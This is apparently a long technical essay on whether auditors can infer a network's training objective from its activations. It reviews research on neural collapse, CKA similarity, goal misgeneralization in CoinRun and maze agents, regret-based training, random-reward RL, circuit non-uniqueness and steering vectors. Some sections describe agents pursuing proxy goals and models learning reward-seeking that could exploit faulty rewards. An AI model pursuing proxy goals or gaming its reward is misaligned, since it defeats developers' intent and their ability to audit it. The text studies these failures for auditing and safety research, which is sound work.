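Some losses for ordinary classification lead to the same arrangement of activations if training goes on long enough. Large classifiers often show a pattern called neural collapse after they learn to classify every training picture correctly. In the last hidden layer, the activations for all the pictures in a class move towards a single point. The points for different classes become equally spaced, as far apart as their distance from the centre allows, and each label's weights point towards its own class. The points form an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. With K classes, the cosine similarity between any two points, measured from their centre, is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three classes and −0.11 for ten.

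Zhou, You and colleagues (2022) proved in *Are All Losses Created Equal* that, under some idealised assumptions, this arrangement is the only optimal solution for a family of losses. The family includes cross-entropy and two variants of it, label smoothing and focal loss. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct label to the others. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so easy pictures count for less. With γ = 3 and p = 0.9, the factor is 0.001. Earlier work had established a similar result for squared error, which penalises the squared difference between each logit and its target.

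These losses treat all wrong labels alike. For a given average gap between the correct label's logit and the others, the loss is lowest when all the wrong labels have equal logits. Training also penalizes large weights, and the symmetrical arrangement produces the required gap with the smallest penalty.

The theorem assumes that training can set the last hidden activations freely, as if the earlier layers could map any picture to any activations. It also assumes that every class has the same number of pictures and that training directly penalizes the size of the activations as well as the weights. Finally, it requires fewer classes than activations. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues requires more labels than activations, so no network can meet the conditions of both. GPT-2 has far more tokens than activations, so the theorem about losses doesn't apply to it.

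Even under these assumptions, the networks match only up to rotation and scale, and the scale can depend on the loss. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target probability for the correct label is 0.91 under label smoothing and 1 under cross-entropy. An auditor might be able to tell these losses apart from the network's confidence on its training images alone.

Zhou and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 for 800 passes through the data with each of the four losses. In every case, the activations came close to full collapse, and accuracy on test pictures was nearly the same. With narrower networks or less training, the losses sometimes produced noticeably different accuracies. The theorem covers only the activations for training pictures, and the paper cites earlier experiments in which the activations for test pictures did not collapse.

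### Nine losses in one kind of network

In an older experiment, described in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) stopped training sooner. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with nine losses, using eight seeds for each loss and choosing when to stop based on accuracy on pictures held out from training. All nine losses used the same labels but differed in how they scored mistakes or limited the size of activations and weights. They were therefore much closer in aim than a reward for landing beside cows and a reward for landing on grass.

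To compare layers, Kornblith and colleagues used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which works as follows:

1. Show both networks the same n pictures, and subtract each unit's average activation.
2. For each network, make an n × n table. The entry for two pictures is the product of their lists of activations, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.
3. Treat each table as one long list of numbers, and calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists.

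The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating or reflecting the activations doesn't change it, and neither does multiplying them all by the same number. Multiplying them by other invertible matrices can change it, even though this has no effect on CCA. The next table compares the first linear network with three others, using the pictures of the beach, the meadow and the cow on grass, plus a picture of a street with neither feature.

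| Second network | Same outputs as the first? | Mean CCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer changed by Q, output weights 5 and −20 | Yes | 1 | 0.71 |
| Same hidden layer, output weights 3 and 5 | No | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden activations multiplied by −1, output weights 5 and 3 | No, 5 becomes −5 | 1 | 1 |

The only network that computes the same function as the first has the lowest CKA similarity to it, while a network that reverses every output has a perfect score.

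When Kornblith and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with different losses, most layers had similar activations. Consistent differences between losses appeared only in the last third of the network, where they were large. In the last hidden layer, 93% of activations were non-zero after training with standard cross-entropy, compared with fewer than 25% after training with squared error. Another measure, class separation, is 0 if pictures of the same class are as spread out as pictures in general, and 1 if each class has shrunk to a point. It averaged 0.349 for cross-entropy, 0.420 for label smoothing and 0.845 for squared error. Each average had a margin of at most 0.0003, and the loss had a far greater effect than the seed.

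The ImageNet networks hadn't reached neural collapse, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that these losses produce the same arrangement. The networks classified only 92% to 94% of their training pictures correctly, and their representations of pictures in the same class were still well spread out. Zhou and colleagues expect losses to give different results in this situation. The loss's effect on a network's representations therefore depends on how long the network trained.

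Class separation also depends on a loss's settings. Cosine softmax, one of the nine losses, compares the directions of activations and label weights, and has a setting called the temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.236 to 0.770, which covers most of the range across all nine losses. At a temperature of 0.02, class separation was 0.358, close to the 0.349 for standard cross-entropy, and both losses had an accuracy of 77.0%. An auditor who had only these measurements and didn't know the temperature could easily confuse the two.

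Differences in the last hidden layer affected how useful the networks were for other tasks. A simple classifier that used this layer's activations to recognise car models was right 60% of the time after training with cross-entropy, but only 15% of the time after training with squared error, although the two kinds of network were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. When Kornblith and colleagues further trained all the layers on the car pictures, the accuracies were 91.3% and 91.4%, so the original loss no longer made a practical difference.

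An auditor might have been able to identify these losses without white-box access. Kornblith and colleagues took pictures that two networks both misclassified and counted how often the networks gave the same wrong answer. Networks trained with the same loss agreed more often than those trained with different losses, and the networks fell into groups by loss, except that two similar losses were mixed together.

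### Using a similarity score to infer the objective

A CKA of 0.95 means little until we know what scores are normal. Suppose that, in an early layer, 95% of pairs of networks with the same loss score above 0.9, but so do 90% of pairs with different losses. A score above 0.9 would then multiply the odds that two networks had the same loss by only 95/90, or about 1.06. In a late layer where the percentages were 95% and 5%, it would multiply the odds by 19. An auditor needs reference networks to estimate these percentages, and they should match the audited network in architecture, data, settings and length of training.

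Measured similarity also depends on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets using CKA. The models grouped most clearly by type of objective, such as predicting labels or matching pictures to captions. But the similarity of two models could change considerably from one dataset to another, especially when their average score was neither very high nor very low. The grouping is weaker evidence about objectives than a controlled experiment would provide, because models with the same type of objective often had similar training data, architectures or sizes.

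With good reference networks, a similarity score can rule out some objectives. If a ResNet-50 resembled the cross-entropy networks in its late layers as closely as they resembled each other, and didn't resemble the squared-error networks, an auditor who knew the rest of its training could safely reject squared error. But the auditor couldn't reject a loss that none of the reference networks were trained with, because it might produce the same activations.

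References can't help if two objectives gave the same updates throughout training, as they did for the mathematics tutors rewarded for truth and for agreement. If the tutors started from the same seed, CCA and CKA both equal 1 at every layer, for any set of prompts. With different seeds the scores might be lower, but they would be just as low for two tutors that were both trained for truth.

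## Experiments on goals that training could not tell apart

The tutors trained for truth and for agreement were invented, but researchers have trained real agents in environments where two goals always earn the same reward. They then changed the environment so that the two goals required different actions, and observed what the agents did. In most of these experiments, they compared only scores or behaviour. In a few, they examined activations or weights, and some of those examinations revealed differences that weren't visible in behaviour.

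### An agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes. After training, the agents reliably reached the coin. But when the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

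Suppose the researchers had instead given a reward of 10 for reaching the end of the level. The two rewards are training-equivalent on these levels, so training with the same seed would have produced exactly the same agent. The choice between them therefore can't explain why the agents went for the end, and the explanation must lie in the levels, the network's design, the training method or the seed. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several seeds, so the seed was probably not the main cause. They expect agents to learn a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earned the same reward in training, when it depends on simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

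When the agent goes to the end of the level, its goal could be to move right or to reach the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

The agent also had a critic, which estimates future reward to help the training method judge each action. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. An auditor who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

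Training can fail to distinguish two visual features, just as it can fail to distinguish a coin from a location. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training target had been both yellow and a diagonal line, so going to either object was consistent with training.

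These experiments compare behaviour and the critic's outputs, not weights. Even the claim that the agents had goals rests on behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues suggested a way to make it precise. They ask whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent was trying to reach a particular place or if it was following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, they tested a policy that still went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and calculated a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

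### Looking for the coin inside the agent

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, wanted CoinRun agents to ask for help in unfamiliar situations. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end and an expert with the coin in random places. The first agent could then hand control to the expert for a step at a time. At first, it did so whenever its action probabilities indicated uncertainty. It rarely asked when it came across the misplaced coin. Most requests came at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and asking at random times would have worked better.

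To see how much better a method could do, the researchers trained two controllers to decide which agent should act at each step. One received the screen image, and the other received only the activations of the first agent's second-to-last layer.

| What the controller received | Help requests when the coin was present | Help requests when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Picture on the screen | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
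| The agent's activations | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The second controller tended to ask for help near ledges, where many of the coins were, but its requests didn't seem to depend on the coin. Trinh and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

This evidence about activations is indirect. Asking for help near ledges worked very well, so the controller may have gained little from using information about the coin, even if it was available. A probe trained to locate the coin would be a more direct test, and could also be tried on earlier layers. Some agents may detect the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss a coin that was invisible to it, and their agents missed the real coin less often.

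If Trinh and colleagues are right, an auditor who searches the agent for its intended goal, the coin, will find nothing, because training never required the agent to tell a coin from the end of a level. An agent that doesn't represent coins can't be pursuing them, so the auditor could reject it without knowing what it does pursue. But the auditor might also conclude that the developers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level. That would be wrong, because the missing representation is evidence about the goal the agent learned rather than the objective it was trained on.

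Finding a representation of the coin wouldn't show that the agent's goal is to reach it, either. Sevetlidis's construction showed that a network can represent the time of day without using it, and an agent could likewise represent a coin and still run past it.

### Training levels that separate two goals

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it randomly in just 2% of training levels made their agents much more likely to pursue it, and that moving it more often helped further. But a little variety isn't always enough. In one of their mazes, the reward was cheese that always lay in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region around that corner, the agents kept going to the corner until the region was quite large.

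In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out what kind of variety is needed. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, and distinguishing if at least one such policy does worse on the intended goal. For a mouse that might be pursuing either cheese or the corner, a maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, while most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

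This condition is weaker than training equivalence, because goals with the same best policies can still lead to different updates. The definition depends only on whether training in that level would discourage a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly.

Ordinary training is meant to maximize the average return over all the training levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always pursues the corner loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training stops a little short of the best possible average. If it stops within ε of that average, and α is no greater than ε, then a mouse that ignores the cheese is an acceptable result. For example, if 1% of the levels are distinguishing, we can't tell from a training score within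 0.01 of perfect whether the mouse is pursuing the cheese or the corner. The theorem shows that training could produce either mouse, but we can't use it to predict which.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret instead, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the policy's regret is high and adds them to the training set. A corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere, so the adversary fills the training set with levels that distinguish seeking cheese from seeking the corner, without anyone having to know the proxy goal in advance.

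This method provably works if training and the adversary are good enough. If policies can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy whose worst regret is within ε of zero therefore has regret of at most ε in every level, and in any mixture of levels it meets later. The proof assumes that developers can build levels that distinguish the goals and that the reward is correct in those levels.

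Their experiments compared scores in three grid games where between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels distinguished the intended goal from a proxy goal. In two of the games, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that pursued the cheese with only 1% distinguishing levels. The best method, which used the exact regret, worked in every game even at 0.001%.

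Developers usually have to estimate regret, because they don't know the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the highest return an agent had achieved so far in the level instead. This estimate worked badly in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests, because agents rarely got a high return by chance in the distinguishing levels. Training with the most flexible adversary then did worse than ordinary training. When no training level was distinguishing, regret-based training helped only if the adversary could create distinguishing ones by editing other levels.

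### Changes inside a network whose behaviour stays the same

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied a simpler cheese game, on an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. In some training games the cheese was in the top left corner, and in others it could be anywhere. Training often went through three phases:

1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
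2. The mouse heads for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it can.
3. The mouse goes straight to the cheese.

The network kept changing during the third phase, even though its policy hardly changed. The researchers estimated the network's local learning coefficient, which is lower when more nearby settings of the weights would perform equally well. The coefficient fell during the third phase in every run, which suggests that training was simplifying how the network carried out the same policy.

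To see what was changing, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, measured the susceptibility of parts of the network to different arrangements of mouse and cheese. A part's susceptibility to an arrangement is how much more or less precisely its weights would have to be set if games began slightly more often from that arrangement. If it is far from zero, that part probably matters for how the network acts from there. The researchers calculated it without retraining the network. They sampled many slightly altered copies of the network's weights, favouring copies that still played well, and checked whether changes to one part that harmed play in general did more or less harm in games from that arrangement.

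At the start of the third phase, the susceptibilities fell into two clusters. One contained arrangements with the mouse to the right of the cheese, below it, or both, where heading for the corner had already been a good policy. The other contained the rest. The mouse now played about equally well from both, so an observer couldn't have found the clusters from its behaviour. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network had kept a simple routine from the second phase and added a more complicated one for the other arrangements. The clusters gradually merged during the third phase, and the spread of the susceptibilities shrank about sevenfold on average across ten runs.

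A few arrangements already stood out in the susceptibilities during the first phase, when the mouse's moves didn't depend on the cheese at all. The mouse never reached the cheese from these arrangements, but when the researchers removed them from training, only 67% of runs reached the third phase, compared with 91% in normal training. Removing a matching set of other arrangements made little difference, with 89% of runs reaching the third phase.

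The researchers then looked for a record of training history in the susceptibilities. With slightly different settings, 25 of 104 runs skipped the second phase. At the end of training, their average susceptibilities differed from those of the other 79. The longer a run had spent in the second phase, the more clearly one group of arrangements stood out at the end, but the correlation was only 0.37 in magnitude. Most of this effect probably came from timing, because runs that reached the third phase later had less time for their clusters to merge. When the researchers compared runs 6,000 updates after each had entered the third phase, the difference between those that had skipped the second phase and those that hadn't was no longer statistically significant. The susceptibilities held some information about training history, but far too little to reconstruct the history of a single network.

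Changing the training data left a much clearer trace. When the cheese could be anywhere in every game, the network treated only arrangements with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese as special in about 15% of runs. When the researchers replaced 30% of the games with ones that started in that arrangement, the figure rose to 77%. Going straight to the cheese is the best policy in both cases. Suppose an auditor knows that a fair coin decided which data a network trained on, and guesses "extra games from the right" whenever only that direction is special. The auditor will be wrong about 19% of the time. But both sets of networks trained on the same reward, so the auditor is guessing the training data, not the objective.

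The auditor's findings would also depend on when they looked and which test they used. When the cheese could be anywhere, 80 of 101 networks had one or two special directions early in the third phase, but the same test found special directions in only 2 of 97 at the end of training. The researchers could still detect them with another method, in which they added a pattern to the network's activations that pushed the mouse away from the cheese and measured how strong the pattern had to be. Directions that had been special early on were still harder to disrupt at the end.

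Different directions became special with different seeds, even when the reward, data and final policy were the same. Which directions did so depended mostly on the starting weights. These results come from one game with 14,520 possible arrangements, in which the researchers could calculate regret exactly, which they can't do for a language model.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, by giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. It rose by 29.1 points when the model was rewarded for correct answers instead.

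The result is surprising because random rewards should teach a model nothing. GRPO makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, but a coin toss favours right and wrong answers equally often. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describe the general rule. If errors are random, the speed of learning should be proportional to

J = 1 − (fraction of wrong answers rewarded) − (fraction of right answers rejected).

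For a coin toss, J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. They cite an experiment on a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, that fits this rule. When the rewards were wrong for 40% of questions (J = 0.2), the model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% for correct rewards. When they were wrong for 50% of questions, the model learned nothing.

Shao and colleagues attributed the gains from random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a probability. If the limit is 20%, a piece of text with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Even with random rewards, training might therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. If the methods it already used most were good ones, its score would rise.

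Wu and colleagues found evidence that the Qwen-Math models had already seen problems from MATH-500. If so, random rewards may have only strengthened memorised solutions. Oertell and colleagues attributed the gains from random rewards to details of the training methods and flaws in evaluation. In their own experiments, random rewards didn't reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree with parts of all these explanations. They calculated that the direct effect of clipping is too small to provide a useful signal. Clipping makes a model's answers more predictable, but they found that this alone isn't enough to make the answers better. They also saw similar gains in models from the Llama and QwQ families, so memorised problems in Qwen-Math can't be the whole explanation. Their own explanation is based on how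 random rewards disagree with correct ones, and it allows for gains even when a model hasn't seen the test problems.

Whichever explanation is right, the experiment compared scores, which are very weak evidence of how similar two networks are. Two models that each solve 350 of the 500 problems might have only 200 solved problems in common. Even if they solved the same problems, their activations and weights could differ.

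In this case, the weights almost certainly differed. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question, some right and some wrong. If a coin toss sets each reward, the chance that all eight rewards are correct is 1 in 256. Any other pattern of tosses gives a different update, so a run with random rewards would diverge from a run with correct rewards almost immediately, even with the same seed. An auditor might find it easy to tell the resulting networks apart, but we can't judge that from their similar scores.

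These experiments show that a high score reveals little about the training objective. Much of the improvement may have come from abilities the model already had, which either reward could bring out.

### Varied training and strategies that work everywhere

The experiments with coins and cheese suggest that training an agent in more varied situations helps it learn the intended goal. But variety may also affect which general strategies the agent learns. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. One trait that might spread is reward-seeking, or working out what will earn reward and then doing it.

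According to the hypothesis in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and a toy model illustrates how this could happen. Suppose that a model thinks about how to earn reward with probability p. Its average reward in an environment is then

p × (average reward when it does) + (1 − p) × (average reward when it doesn't).

As long as the first average is higher, training increases p. Meanwhile, the model learns skills that suit the environment, and these raise the second average. If the second average catches up before p has grown much, reward-seeking stays rare.

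Suppose training consists of 10,000 games. In a single environment, the model can use all of them to learn the local skills, but with 100 environments it gets only 100 games for each. A habit of thinking about reward can carry over between environments, so all 10,000 games can strengthen it. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to prevail over the local skills.

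This assumes that reward-seeking gives the model an early advantage and that it carries over better than other skills do. Arithmetic also carries over well, and so might a habit of doing what the user asks. Researchers are only beginning to test language models for reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce one positive result on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

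Reward-seeking is also a proxy goal that more varied training can't expose. Developers can test whether the drone rewarded for landing beside cows is pursuing cows or grass by adding a farm where the cows are on a beach. But as long as the reward is correct, a drone that pursues cows and a drone that pursues reward should land in the same place on every farm. They would behave differently only where the reward is missing or wrong, for example if the drone could earn it by landing beside a cardboard cow. Adding a farm with a cardboard cow to training, without correcting the reward, would favour the drone that pursues reward.

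## Does one network have one correct explanation?

A network's weights specify every step of its calculation, but a list of billions of multiplications isn't an explanation people can use, so interpretability researchers look for something shorter. They often write about "the circuit" for a task as if there could be only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively and usually found many explanations that passed the field's own tests.

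### Starting with a circuit or an algorithm

Méloux and colleagues require an explanation to specify an algorithm and where in the network each step happens. They describe two strategies for finding such an explanation.

In the circuit-first strategy, researchers look for a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when they remove everything else. They then give each unit in this circuit a meaning and check that the meanings are consistent. For example, if they read the activations of two units as 0s and 1s, the value they read from any unit that these two feed into must follow from the two units' values by a logical rule.

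In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers propose an algorithm and look for units that carry out its steps. They test each candidate with an interchange intervention, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Take the XOR function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for it works out "at least one" and "not both", and outputs 1 if both are true. To test whether a certain unit holds "not both", researchers would:

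1. Run the network on the inputs 0 and 1, where "not both" is true, and record the unit's activation.
2. Run it on 1 and 1, where "not both" is false, but replace the unit's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the output changes from 0 to 1, as the algorithm predicts when "at least one" and "not both" are both true.

Each run has four possible inputs, so there are 16 combinations to try. The match is perfect if the network and the algorithm agree on all 16 for every step of the algorithm.

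### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that computed it perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Starting with an algorithm and then looking for it in the network also produced many explanations. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly. Together, the two algorithms had 159 different mappings onto the network's units, not counting mappings that were narrower versions of others.

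A second XOR network shows how one circuit can have so many interpretations. The table gives one unit's activation and two ways to convert it into a 0 or a 1.

| Inputs | Activation | Read as 1 if above −0.003 | Read as 1 if above 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0 and one 1 | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The unit computes "not both" with the lower threshold and "neither" with the higher one. Another unit in the same layer has the same ambiguity, so a researcher can read this unit as "not both" and its neighbour as "neither", or the other way round. Either way, later units combine the two outputs into "not both, and not neither", which is XOR. The circuit had 24 readings in all.

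These two readings conflict only because each unit has to stand for a 0 or a 1. If we say that the unit's activation falls as the number of 1s in the input rises, we cover both thresholds. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that the same circuit has different interpretations at different levels of detail.

Some of the algorithms also differ only in wording. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR on this second network, and four passed. Two of these, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", used the same units with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. The totals are therefore higher than the number of distinct explanations. But some of the differences are real. In this network, for instance, either of two units could play the role of "at least one".

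When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit-first counts are underestimates because they include only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first mapping, and none had exactly one circuit-first reading.

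Large networks also learn many tasks, which might leave less room for alternative explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three-unit layers on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four. Beyond four, they found no significant change.

They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units and a single output. The whole network had far too many circuits to check, so they searched only the small layers at the end, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked. Each of these can be joined to all of the earlier layers, so the full network also has at least 3,209 working circuits. The problem therefore also occurs with real images, although all the alternatives they counted were in layers of three units.

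### Circuits in language models

Language models are too large for an exhaustive search, but researchers can look for a second circuit after finding one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for a standard test of GPT-2. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". The researchers found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time, even with all other connections set to zero. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

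A circuit of just three connections was right 86.7% of the time by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who removed only one connection at a time would have concluded that none of the three mattered.

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that involved copying earlier text, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The search method keeps only some of the redundant connections, and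 small differences in the text can change which ones it keeps.

To check their method, Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two different rules, copying in some cases and recalling a memorised answer in others. The method showed that the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as in connections, so it can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. A single task can also involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit from one version of a task sometimes worked poorly on other versions.

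In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) searched exhaustively by considering only 12 units at a time. To answer one question with "Scar", a model first had to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 units while the model answered a second question, about the main character, and copied them into its run on the first question. The model then answered "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units, and in one model four units were enough to make it prefer "Simba".

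Across three models, copying all 12 units changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, copying either of two subsets with no units in common was enough to change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident of its original answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern should be tested again on new cases.

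### Are steering vectors unique?

Researchers can change how a language model writes by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations of one layer. To make a vector for formality, they collect pairs of prompts, one calling for formal text and the other for informal text, and average the difference in activations across the pairs. Even if adding this vector makes the model's writing more formal, the vector may not be the model's representation of formality.

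Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect. Let v be the steering vector and α the strength with which we add it. The Jacobian, J, is a matrix that records how much each logit changes when each activation changes slightly. For small changes, adding αv to the activations changes the logits by about αJv. Now suppose there is another vector n for which Jn = 0. Then

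J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,

so v + n has the same effect as v, and so does v plus any multiple of n. The vectors that J turns into zero form its null space.

The argument works only if the null space contains a nonzero vector. Each logit gives one equation for n, and each activation gives one unknown. One of the tested models, Llama-3.1-8B, has 4,096 activations in a layer and many more possible tokens, each with its own logit. With more equations than unknowns, the only solution may be n = 0. For example, if there are two activations and the rows of J are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), both entries of n must be zero. The same n would also have to work for every prompt, and each prompt has its own Jacobian.

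Some networks have an exact null space. GPT-2 subtracts the average activation each time a layer reads its input, so adding the same number to every activation has no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama and Qwen models, which don't subtract the average. They acknowledge that the Jacobian's rank could be as high as the number of activations, which would leave no null space, but argue that in practice its effective rank is much lower.

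Their evidence is that activations varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 directions in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. But these numbers measure how activations vary between prompts, whereas the Jacobian describes how the output responds when someone changes them. A model might respond strongly to a change that never occurs by itself. The measurement also used 200 prompts, and if each supplied one list of activations, as their definitions suggest, the activations could vary in at most 199 directions in any model. Venkatesh and Kurapath say they didn't directly verify that the directions in which activations vary are the same as those the output responds to.

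They also tested the claim by steering the two models for five traits, such as formality and politeness. They used classifiers to score each trait in text produced with v and in text produced with v plus a random vector at right angles to it. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

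We would expect small effects if the added vectors were short compared with v. In this test they had a length of 1, so if v had a length of 10, adding one of them would turn it by less than six degrees. A different test, which measured the logits directly, used added vectors as long as v, and by that measure v and the altered vector were far from equivalent. Steering Qwen for formality moved its logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. Over the five traits, the second movement was 85% to 105% as large as the first in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as large in Llama.

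Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits even further. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector moved them 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as the replacement did. But replacing v means removing it and adding something nearly perpendicular, so the change is about √2 times as long as adding the perpendicular vector alone. If the logits were equally sensitive in every direction, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71.

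The classifiers' scores may have stayed similar because the altered vector still contains all of v. The extra part can change word choice without making the text more or less formal, and a classifier that gives a whole text one score would miss most of this. Weak steering would also produce small differences, because the test compares two steered versions with each other, not with unsteered text. In Llama, two sentiment vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54) gave a d of only 0.19. The vectors might be equivalent, or neither might have changed sentiment much.

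On one set of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, but greater variance would normally make d smaller.

If steering with a vector makes text more formal, the vector contains something that affects formality, but other vectors may contain it too. The experiments support this conclusion, which is enough to cast doubt on many claims about representations, but they don't establish that infinitely many vectors are exactly equivalent.

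### Information that a network doesn't use

A probe can find information that a network's later layers don't use. For example, someone could add the time of day to the cow recogniser without changing its output, and a probe could still find it. Ordinary training can also leave unused information in a layer, because the layer's activations carry a lot of information about the input and later layers use only some of it.

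*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes and interventions pointed to different layers in vision models trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the number of objects from the activations for the image patches that contained them. But changing those activations had no effect on the answer, apparently because the model no longer passed information from those patches to its output. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but changing their activations did affect the answer.

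A probe may also rely on different features than the model does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that distinguished true from false statements in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke it down into simpler features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

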